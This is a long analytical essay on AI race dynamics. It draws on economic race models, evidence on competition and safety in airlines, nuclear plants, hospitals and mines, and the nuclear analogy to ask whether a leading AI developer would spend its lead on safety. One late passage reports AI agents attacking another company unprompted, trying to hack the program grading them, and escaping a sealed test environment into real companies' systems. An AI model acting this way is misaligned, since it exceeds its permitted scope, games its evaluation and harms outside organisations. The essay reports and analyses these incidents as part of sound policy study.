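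Even a lone team may choose less than full safety if safety reduces the prize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full safety would use up 80 per cent of the prize and partial safety proportionally less. If s is both the level of safety and the chance of avoiding disaster, the team's expected share of the prize is s(1 − 0.8s). This is highest at s = 0.625, so the team accepts a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster. It would still choose full safety if that used up half the prize or less.

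A lone team's reason to invest in safety also depends on how much a disaster would hurt it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that giving every team a payoff of zero after a disaster assumes the disaster hits them all equally. If a disaster left the lone team with a payoff of 0.5 instead, the best level of safety in the same invented example would fall to about 0.31.

### What later race models change

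Emery and colleagues relax two of the original assumptions. In their model, a team with slightly better performance is no longer certain to win, which makes cutting corners less rewarding and the race generally less dangerous. Losing teams can also cause disasters, which raises the risk because trailing teams tend to be the least careful and every team can rely on the others' efforts. A leader's caution therefore protects people less if the teams behind it are building the same thing.

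How those teams behave depends on how far behind they are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a distant laggard usually does not cut corners, since it would have little chance of winning even if it did. A capable laggard that hates to lose is much more dangerous. This agrees with the experiment in which participants who fell behind leaned towards unsafe choices. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states then deploy more dangerous versions of it.

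Several models support having fewer developers or one clear leader. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer produces as much safety as the government wants, because the developer then has enough money both to win and to be careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects success to leave it worse off.

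*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers an explanation for this kind of behaviour. A catastrophe harms winners and losers alike, so a firm that expects its rival to go ahead cannot protect itself by holding back, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. A firm with no rival can avoid the catastrophe by waiting, so its decision does depend on how large the catastrophe would be.

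Rivals do not always race, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the danger to their own profits is high enough, the leader pauses after going a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while.

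*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a monopolist for whom each advance raises profits but might cause a disaster that ends them for good. The monopolist keeps advancing as long as the next step's percentage gain in profit exceeds its percentage risk of disaster. It would take a 1 per cent risk of ending the whole industry to raise its profits by 2 per cent. Two competing firms go at least as far and may go further, so the monopolist is more cautious in this model but still takes serious risks.

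Gan provides a way to estimate how large the difference could be. A racing laboratory in his model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces total risk by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly the market rewards early arrival, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. In Gan's example of three laboratories, this comes to 8.3 per cent a month. With one laboratory, the second term disappears, leaving only r, which is 0.25 per cent a month. A lone laboratory would then take the slow path that Gan calculates for a common rule, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

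That is a huge effect, but Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario rather than from data. The laboratories in his model also care only about what they have at the end, earn nothing from customers along the way, and ignore losses to outsiders. When he makes all three racing laboratories put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety instead of 5 per cent, they do more capabilities research in response, and the risk falls only to about 54 per cent.

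### How long would a holder wait?

A simple calculation shows how the cost of waiting and the share of harm interact. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose the holder of a new technology would face a probability p of disaster if it used the technology at once. Each year of safety work reduces the risk at a rate k, so after T years the risk is p e^(−kT). A disaster would cost the holder L, and each year of delay costs it d. It chooses T to minimise

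L p e^(−kT) + dT

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The two are equal when k p L e^(−kT) = d, which gives

T = (1/k) ln(k p L / d)

If the right-hand side is negative, the holder does not wait at all. Let p be 0.2 and k be 0.5 a year, so each year removes about 39 per cent of the remaining risk. Let the total harm from a disaster be 100, and suppose a rival raises the yearly cost of delay from 1 to 3.

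| Situation | Harm to the holder (L) | Yearly cost of delay (d) | Delay in years (T) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, holder bears all the harm | 100 | 3 | 2.4 | 6% |
| No rival, holder bears all the harm | 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 2% |
| No rival, holder bears a fifth of the harm | 20 | 1 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Rival, holder bears a fifth of the harm | 20 | 3 | 0 | 20% |

With these numbers, removing the rival reduces the risk only if the holder bears more than a tenth of the harm. If it bears less, it does not wait, with or without a rival. A lone holder that bears a fifth of the harm waits less time than a racing holder that bears all of it, and would have to bear more than a third to wait longer.

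The speed of learning also matters. If k were only 0.05, even a lone holder that bore all the harm would not wait, because a year of work would achieve too little. Amodei gives a similar reason for thinking that a slowdown in 2023 would have done little good.

The calculation assumes that losing a rival makes delay less costly. Arrow's example gives some support for this, since a year without the invention costs a secure monopolist 500, while a year in which a newcomer has it costs the monopolist 900. But a company that was earning almost nothing in a competitive market could expect much larger profits once it had the market to itself, and delay would postpone them, so d might rise. The formula also assumes that managers weigh costs and risks carefully on the owner's behalf, which they may not do when nobody is pressing them.

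## What do organisations do when competitive pressure falls?

Organisations under less competitive pressure tend to work less efficiently, but they do not reliably become safer or more dangerous. American airlines have had fewer accidents after profitable years, which suggests that financial comfort improves safety. But American nuclear plants do not seem to have become less safe when they began to compete. Competition between English hospitals may have increased deaths in the 1990s and reduced them after 2006.

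Theories about profit cannot explain all of this, because they treat a company as one person who wants money. A company's managers and staff also want good pay, interesting work, prestige and freedom from trouble. Strong competition limits how far they can pursue these aims, since a company that wastes too much will fail.

### The quiet life and the uses of slack

The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". He thought that a monopolist would often forgo the last part of its possible profit because earning it takes effort and worry. A manager who wants a quiet life may be slow to launch a dangerous product, but equally slow to reopen a settled design when an engineer finds a fault in it.

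In 1966 the American economist Harvey Leibenstein used the term X-inefficiency for the gap between what an organisation produces and what it could produce with the same people, machines and materials. One of his examples was a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other, until new managers began to improve the weaker refinery with the same workforce. Leibenstein thought these losses were usually much larger than the harm monopolies did through high prices.

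George Stigler, another economist, objected in 1976 that the missing output may not be waste, because people get an easier day in exchange. If he was right, a relaxed organisation might be safer, since tired and hurried people make mistakes.

Richard Cyert and James March had a more favourable view of slack. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they argued that slack helps a company survive a bad year and lets its departments try projects that they could not justify on a tight budget. Much of the basic research at Bell Labs fits this description. A company in trouble also looks for new ideas, but it tends to look close to the immediate problem and take the first answer that works. Cyert and March also thought that an organisation's targets rise with its results, so success does not satisfy it for long.

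### What happened to effort

In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, could therefore compare factories whose managers were newly protected with others in the same local economy whose managers were not.

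Wages rose in the protected companies, especially for office staff, while productivity and profits fell. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that managers who are not closely watched may prefer a quiet life to building an empire. If holders of a dangerous technology behaved the same way, they would build less but also keep more old equipment in service.

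The takeover laws reduced pressure from investors, not from rivals. In 2010, Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that such laws hurt companies' performance in industries with little competition but had no significant effect in competitive ones. Competition apparently kept managers working hard even when investors could not easily remove them.

Iron mining offers a more direct test of competition. For nearly a century, mines around the Great Lakes had no foreign competitors for the region's steelmakers, because iron ore is cheap and heavy and cost too much to ship there from abroad. *What Determines Productivity* (Schmitz, 2005) studies what happened when the mines lost this protection. Steel production in America and Europe collapsed after 1979, the price of ore fell, and Brazilian companies began offering ore in Chicago for less than the local mines charged.

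Output per hour of work in the American and Canadian mines had barely changed in a decade, then doubled within a few years. Most of the improvement came from changes in working rules. Technology changed little, and in Minnesota the closing of weaker mines never accounted for more than 7 per cent of the gain. Before the crisis, the rules barred machine operators from making even simple repairs. They had to wait for repair staff, who were divided into nearly 30 job classifications and could do only the work in their own.

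At Minnesota's largest mine, the workforce halved and the share doing repairs fell from about half to a quarter, so about three quarters of the repair jobs disappeared. Output still returned to its earlier level. Staff numbers can therefore be misleading evidence, since an outsider who saw half of the workforce doing repairs might have thought that the owners cared a great deal about maintenance.

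The mines also count against Stigler's objection. Workers may have enjoyed the idle time, but the rules left expensive machines idle too, while furnaces and trucks went on burning fuel. Schmitz suggests that the groups involved could not agree on how to share the gains from better rules, or did not trust one another to keep an agreement.

A determined owner can also remove slack without pressure from foreign competitors. The Robe River mine in Australia faced no crisis, but its new owners abruptly changed its working rules in July 1986. Although the union resisted, output rose by about 75 per cent over the next five years and output per hour tripled. It was years before any other Australian mine tried the same.

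Schmitz's study found that when the crisis began, the mines cut back on long-term preventive maintenance. This raised productivity for a time, but a mine that survived would have to resume it. Safety work, like maintenance, costs money now and brings benefits later, so an organisation under sudden pressure may cut it along with real waste.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. She used records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (roughly the share of revenue left after running costs) in the previous year. Accidents can themselves lower profits, so using the earlier year's margin reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of accidents for a cause.

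An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate 7.4 per cent lower. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise. If profits made no difference, an effect at least this large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

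The link was clearest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects airlines, may have enforced its standards on them more strictly.

These results support the idea that organisations use slack to fund safety, and they fit NASA's loss of safety staff when its budget shrank. But a profitable airline can still face strong competition. The deregulation of 1978 is a better test of competition, because the government stopped controlling fares and routes. Until then airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service. Rose describes the worry that deregulated airlines would cut quality where passengers could not easily see it. Her accident data, which run to 1986, show no increase in risk after deregulation.

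Later evidence complicates the link with profits. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, so the risk was highest for airlines close to their goal.

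Cyert and March's theory may explain this. An airline far above its financial goal has money to spare, and one far below it has to re-examine how it operates. An airline close to its goal can reach it with a small saving, which it may make by spending less on safety. NASA's managers were in a similar position before the loss of Columbia, because they had a deadline they could only just meet.

Madsen judged each airline against its own recent results, so a company that has been comfortable for years may be little safer for it. His findings about struggling airlines are harder to reconcile with Rose's, because the less profitable small airlines in her study had more accidents. The two studies cover different periods and measure success differently, and their disagreement remains unresolved.

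### Nuclear plants that had to compete

Until the late 1990s, most American nuclear plants belonged to regulated utilities, which charged prices based on their costs. Independent companies then bought about half of the country's reactors and sold the electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales.

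Safety at the sold plants seemed to improve. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The reactors' output also rose by about 10 percentage points of capacity, so the owners had not made them safer by running them less.

Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them more. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns 20 dollars above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, every day out of service loses its owner 480,000 dollars. A regulated utility could often pass much of the cost of an outage on to its customers. Benson (2019) makes a related point in *Unbundling the Atom* that when monopolies earn a set return on their investment, as AT&T did, their profit does not depend on how well they run what they own.

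The improvement in safety may be smaller than Hausman first reported. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the figures for unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found that the sales had a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The dispute casts doubt on the claim that competition made reactors safer, but it doesn't support the original fear that competition would make them more dangerous.

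Neither side could measure the most important risk, a reactor meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare. Researchers instead count smaller events and assume that plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a disaster. Hausman also warns that owners about to close a plant may skip repairs because they have no future profits to protect.

### English hospitals and fixed prices

The National Health Service (NHS), which provides most health care in England, has tried competition between hospitals twice. From 1991, hospitals could set their own prices, and they competed for contracts from the public bodies that bought care. The government promoted this competition until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. From 2006, patients could choose from more hospitals, and the government fixed the price of each treatment.

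Most research on these reforms measures hospital quality by deaths after heart attacks. Mordoh (2011) explains that such deaths are fairly common and hard to hide, and that hospitals have little chance to turn away the sickest patients in an emergency. Researchers treat these deaths as a sign of a hospital's overall quality.

In *Competition and Quality* (2003), Propper, Burgess and Gossage used policy changes in the 1990s to test the first reform. They counted each hospital's rivals within a 30-minute drive and followed death rates from 1991 to 1999. Hospitals with more competition had higher death rates but shorter waiting times. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but nobody published death rates for most of that period. A hospital could therefore win contracts by lowering its prices and waiting times while saving money on aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

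Studies of the second reform found the opposite. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared 162 hospitals before and after 2006. Where patients had more hospitals to choose from, they became less likely to die and had shorter stays, at no greater cost. *Does hospital competition save lives* also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in areas with more competition.

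Fixed prices could explain the difference. Suppose the government pays 3,000 pounds for an operation that costs a hospital 2,500. The hospital gains 500 pounds from each extra patient, but it cannot attract patients by charging less, so it has to offer better care. If the fixed price were 2,400 pounds, the hospital would lose 100 pounds on each extra patient and have a reason to deter them. Something like this may have happened in California, where Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town found in 2003 that competition for heart-attack patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, was associated with more deaths. They suspected that the fixed payments were too low.

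The evidence that the 2006 reform helped is not secure. A commentary for the Health Foundation, a British charity, argued that routine hospital records could not fully separate the effects of good care from those of having healthier patients, and that competition had a marginal benefit at best. The timing also raises doubts about the reform's effect. In 2002, hospitals with more rivals still had higher death rates for heart attacks and broken hips. The gap narrowed over the following years, but it began to narrow before patients gained wider choice.

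### Why competition helps in one place and harms in another

Airlines began to compete on fares in 1978 without becoming less safe, so price competition alone does not make an industry dangerous. Their failures were more visible than those of the hospitals of the 1990s. A plane crash is public at once, while a slightly higher death rate among heart-attack patients shows up only when somebody collects the figures. Insurers and crews also have good reasons to watch an airline's record.

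Pressure from passengers probably explains little of the airlines' safety record. Savage, a transport economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it may be the most important part of what they sell. Most passengers cannot tell a very safe airline from a fairly safe one, so they rely on the FAA, which can ground an airline that fails to meet its standards.

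The result for nuclear plants depended just as much on outside inspection. Because a regulator can order an expensive shutdown, a hidden fault can cost the owner money before it causes an accident. Hausman thinks her findings might not hold with a weaker regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the nuclear companies also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because a disaster at any plant would threaten every company.

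Owners still have less reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent a shutdown. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examined an American law that required nuclear plants to have about $660 million of accident cover and limited their liability to that amount. A severe accident could do far more damage, and others would bear the rest of the loss. An owner that loses money on every shutdown may therefore handle common faults carefully but spend too little on preventing rare disasters.

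A monopoly can also do good work when its failures are visible and it bears the consequences. The Bell System, for example, ran a reliable network. Losing a rival is more dangerous when the rival was the only check on the organisation's work, or when customers could punish bad work only by going elsewhere.

### How far the evidence applies to governments

Much of this evidence comes from companies, which, unlike a defence ministry, can go bankrupt or change owners. A ministry also usually has to return any money it saves. Its managers may have even more freedom to choose a quiet life than those of a protected company, unless a legislature or a military enemy keeps pressure on them.

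Public organisations do respond to pressure, however. Most English hospitals were public bodies, and their behaviour seems to have changed with the rules. State companies produced about 60 per cent of Brazil's iron ore, and the country's iron mines made little progress until the government began to sell state companies in 1989. Over the next ten years, output per worker roughly doubled in both public and private companies.

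Outside checks on a government's own dangerous work are harder to arrange. The Atomic Energy Commission both built reactors and judged their safety until Congress divided these jobs between two agencies in 1974. NASA's safety panel could advise against a launch but could not stop one. Even fewer people can see a fault and complain about it in secret programmes.

The studies also concern mature industries with known hazards and years of accident records. Inspectors knew what made an aircraft or reactor safe, so they could tell when a company fell short. Nobody knew this about atomic bombs in 1945, and the holder of a new technology may have to discover its dangers before anyone can check how well the holder prevents them.

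## Does this history tell us what a leading AI developer would do?

The history gives some reason to doubt that a leading AI developer would spend a long lead mainly on safety. But AI differs from bombs and telephones in ways that could make a leader either more or less careful. Direct evidence is scarce, because the leading AI companies have rarely been more than a few months apart. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, but they did so as close competitors, after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

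### How people use the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the technology's early years, strategy between rival states, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Many of them discuss whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is a different question from how a leading developer would use its time ahead.

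Critics say nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. A nuclear weapon has one purpose and governments controlled the bomb from the start, whereas AI has uses across the economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies are likely to fail, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. She also reports a warning that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage, as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would.

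This defence works for borrowing ideas but doesn't help much with prediction. Diplomats can learn from a failed treaty even if AI is nothing like uranium. The American bomb programme helps predict what a future AI developer would do only if the two have similar motives and similar amounts of time.

### How long would a lead last?

The "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* makes the hopeful case that a healthy American lead in AI "gives us margin to get AI safety right". Ord (2022), who studied the development of the atomic bomb, thinks the margin could be almost nothing. Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the American and British work, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Ord argues that even if an AI project were as secure as Los Alamos,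 its rivals would still be close behind when it reached the most dangerous stage. He concludes that developers must work on safety alongside capabilities rather than at the end.

Ord acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many foreign recruits who believed in communism. The argument also has a gap when applied to bombs. The United States kept its monopoly for four years despite the spying, because the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and factories.

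An AI developer has less protection of this kind. A thief who copies a trained model has the finished product and can run it at once on suitable chips. Ord's argument therefore fits AI better than it fits the bomb. Guarding a model against a determined government would also be very hard. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a five-level security scale from RAND researchers. The top level would have to withstand spying organisations with more than 1,000 staff.

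Thieves who stole a trained model would still need chips to run many copies of it, and some researchers want governments to control chips much as they control uranium. According to Hatz, supporters of this idea accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that stealing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

Because AI models are easy to copy, a leading developer would also avoid the slow production that left the United States with few bombs early in its monopoly. With enough chips, it could put thousands of copies of a new model to work on the day training finished.

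AI leads are also much shorter than the atomic one. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate of the gaps between developers in November 2026. The table compares these gaps with the two American nuclear leads, using Ord's dates, and with the extra time Amodei thinks safety research needs.

| Lead or delay | Length |
|---|---|
| American atomic bomb ahead of the Soviet one | 4 years |
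| American hydrogen bomb ahead of the Soviet one | 1 to 3 years, depending on which Soviet test counts |
| American AI companies ahead of Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| One American AI company ahead of the next | Rarely more than a few months |
| Extra time Amodei wants for safety research | "An extra year or two" |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least 6 weeks |

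If these estimates are right, no American company could gain Amodei's extra year by using up its own lead. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week delay. The extra year would require several companies to slow down together, and probably China too if the slowdown lasted much longer.

Leads could grow if AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. If a company were three months ahead and then worked at twice its rival's pace for six months, it would end up nine months ahead, measured by how long the rival would need to reach the same point. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals, who can also use AI in their research.

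### Would rivals let a leader take its time?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a country could hold an uncontested monopoly on the most powerful AI. If the United States tried to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, China would have reason to stop the project before it succeeded. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the AI, and at their mercy if they kept control.

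China would also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Spies could find out what to attack, insiders could tamper with the training data, and hackers could damage the cooling systems or power supply. As a last resort, China could fire missiles at the data centres. Burying a data centre to protect it could make it take three to five times as long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it could be stable if both sides manage it carefully.

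The atomic monopoly offers only weak support for the idea that a rival would sabotage a leading AI project. The Soviet Union did not attack the American bomb plants, perhaps because it had no good way to reach them. It spied on them and built its own bomb. A modern rival could do much more damage, but it would have to judge from outside how close the project was to success, and it would risk retaliation if it acted. The threat of sabotage could also make the project less safe. A leader that expected an attack would have a reason to finish quickly and in secret, and its rival might not believe that a pause was real.

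The same problem affects proposals to merge the Western AI companies into one project. In 2024, an official American commission recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. Supporters expect a merged project to have better security, no domestic rivals and a longer lead over China. Davidson and Hadshar are very unsure, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Rules could limit that power, but the project's controllers could later drop them, whereas separate companies limit one another just by existing. China might also respond to a merger by speeding up its own AI development.

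The bomb programme of the late 1940s resembles a merged AI project created to beat China more closely than it resembles any AI company. One government agency held the technology and had no equal, but its government had a military rival, and the agency put weapons work first. The merged AI project would start with similar priorities.

### Races against imagined rivals

A leader may also fail to relax because it does not know it is ahead. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared its military use. In 1939, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, he helped persuade President Roosevelt to support atomic research. Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, Szilard organised a petition in which 70 scientists asked for limits on using the bomb against Japan, but by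 then the scientists no longer controlled the decision.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had a similar experience at RAND. When he arrived in the summer of 1958, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Analysts feared a surprise attack that would destroy most American bombers on the ground, and they worked urgently to prevent it. In 1961, a new estimate put the Soviet total at four such missiles. The United States, which had been rushing to catch up, had about forty.

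Leaders in these cases sometimes overrated their rivals, but most American officials underrated the Soviet effort to build an atomic bomb. An AI company could make either mistake, because it can test the models its competitors have released but cannot easily see what they have trained but not released. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues that the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint and would race only if each believed the other was racing. If so, good information about the other side could improve safety more than a longer lead would.

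### Does danger to the maker change the motive?

A nuclear weapon needs people to operate it, and its accidents mostly threaten those nearby. AI Frontiers points out that a superintelligence would act by itself and might escape its makers' control. Its developer could be among the first victims, so it would have a stronger reason to prevent a disaster than a company whose failures would harm only strangers.

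The bomb programme faced one danger of this kind, that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. It is encouraging that the scientists checked the danger before the test, but the check took only calculation and did not force them to give up the bomb. An AI developer cannot yet calculate how likely it is to lose control of a future system.

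People also disagree about how large the danger is, and a developer that doubts the danger gets no extra motive from it. A developer that takes it seriously may still accept the risk if losing to a rival looks worse. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race could tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent. A secure lead would help with that particular problem, because the developer could wait without losing to a rival.

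So far, AI systems that have acted outside their instructions have mostly harmed outsiders. In July 2026, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic's Claude had broken out of a supposedly sealed test environment and entered the systems of three real companies. The developers suffered embarrassment and scrutiny, but the computers broken into belonged to other organisations.

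### What the developers did

Anthropic has held back models when it may have been ahead. In the summer of 2022 it finished training its first Claude and decided to keep testing it rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he had wanted to avoid starting a race, though one began anyway. He said he suspected he had been right but it was "not totally clear-cut".

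Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this is the closest thing to a leader giving up its lead out of caution. But a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so holding back a release does not necessarily slow development.

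Anthropic's formal policy now depends more on its competitors. TIME described the original version as a pledge not to release AI above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safety measures. The February 2026 version promises safeguards beyond a baseline only if rivals match them or Anthropic has a clear lead. Because Anthropic and its rivals are usually close, the stronger promise may rarely apply.

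OpenAI slowed down after the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, it paused some training of its newest models for about two weeks before it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, and put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards. OpenAI accepted at least a short delay even though it had close rivals. The attack explains the pause better than OpenAI's market position does, just as accidents and new dangers explain much of the work on weapon safety.

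On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, moving the start of initial training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of that work protects the public from a stolen model, but it also protects Anthropic's lead.

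Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security research during that time. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, and WSOC-TV reports that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with safety, though. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

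### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei had called for a slower pace in September 2026 because of the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

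Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Many of their employees already wanted something similar. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

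Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. The Global Times had some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wanted to keep China from overtaking the United States and supported limits on its access to advanced chips.

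Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If talks fail, he thinks the United States should continue as slowly as it can without losing.

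Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. If it took six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous level, as he supposes, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's extra year or two. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

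In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to the strategy behind the proposal. Anthropic hopes that competing at the frontier will lead other companies to copy its safety practices. Zvi thinks that those practices are still inadequate and that competing also encourages the other companies to race.

### What would an observer need to see?

An observer would first need to know how a developer divides its staff and computing power before and after it pulls ahead. The number of security problems it fixes is weak evidence of that division. Someone outside the company should check how the developer classifies its work, because the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research.

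Outside evaluators could also check claims about delays. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training actually starts. Embedded evaluators could see both. They would be more convincing if the company could not easily dismiss them and they could publish their findings without its permission. METR's report on Anthropic is a promising start, but METR was there at Anthropic's invitation. Even well-informed outsiders may have little influence if they can only give advice, as NASA's safety panel found.

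Commitments are most informative when a company makes them before it has a lead, because it does not yet know exactly what it will have to give up to keep them. A useful commitment would define in advance what counts as a clear lead, name who measures it, and state how much of that lead the company must use for safety. Anthropic's current promises leave most of these decisions to Anthropic.

A law would be harder to abandon. Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for rules that would block the training or release of more capable models unless safety improved too. Hatz describes a related principle from nuclear regulation, under which developers must show that their work keeps risks below set limits. Existing law already makes some statements more credible. Anthropic mentioned a training delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares. Tech Trenches distrusts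 the company but believes a delay took place, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

Anthropic has said it may lengthen its 14-day wait. If it moved a year ahead of every rival and lengthened the wait to several months without an accident prompting the change, that would be good evidence that it was using its lead for safety. If the wait stayed at 14 days, the company would need to show that it was spending the extra time on safety in some other way.
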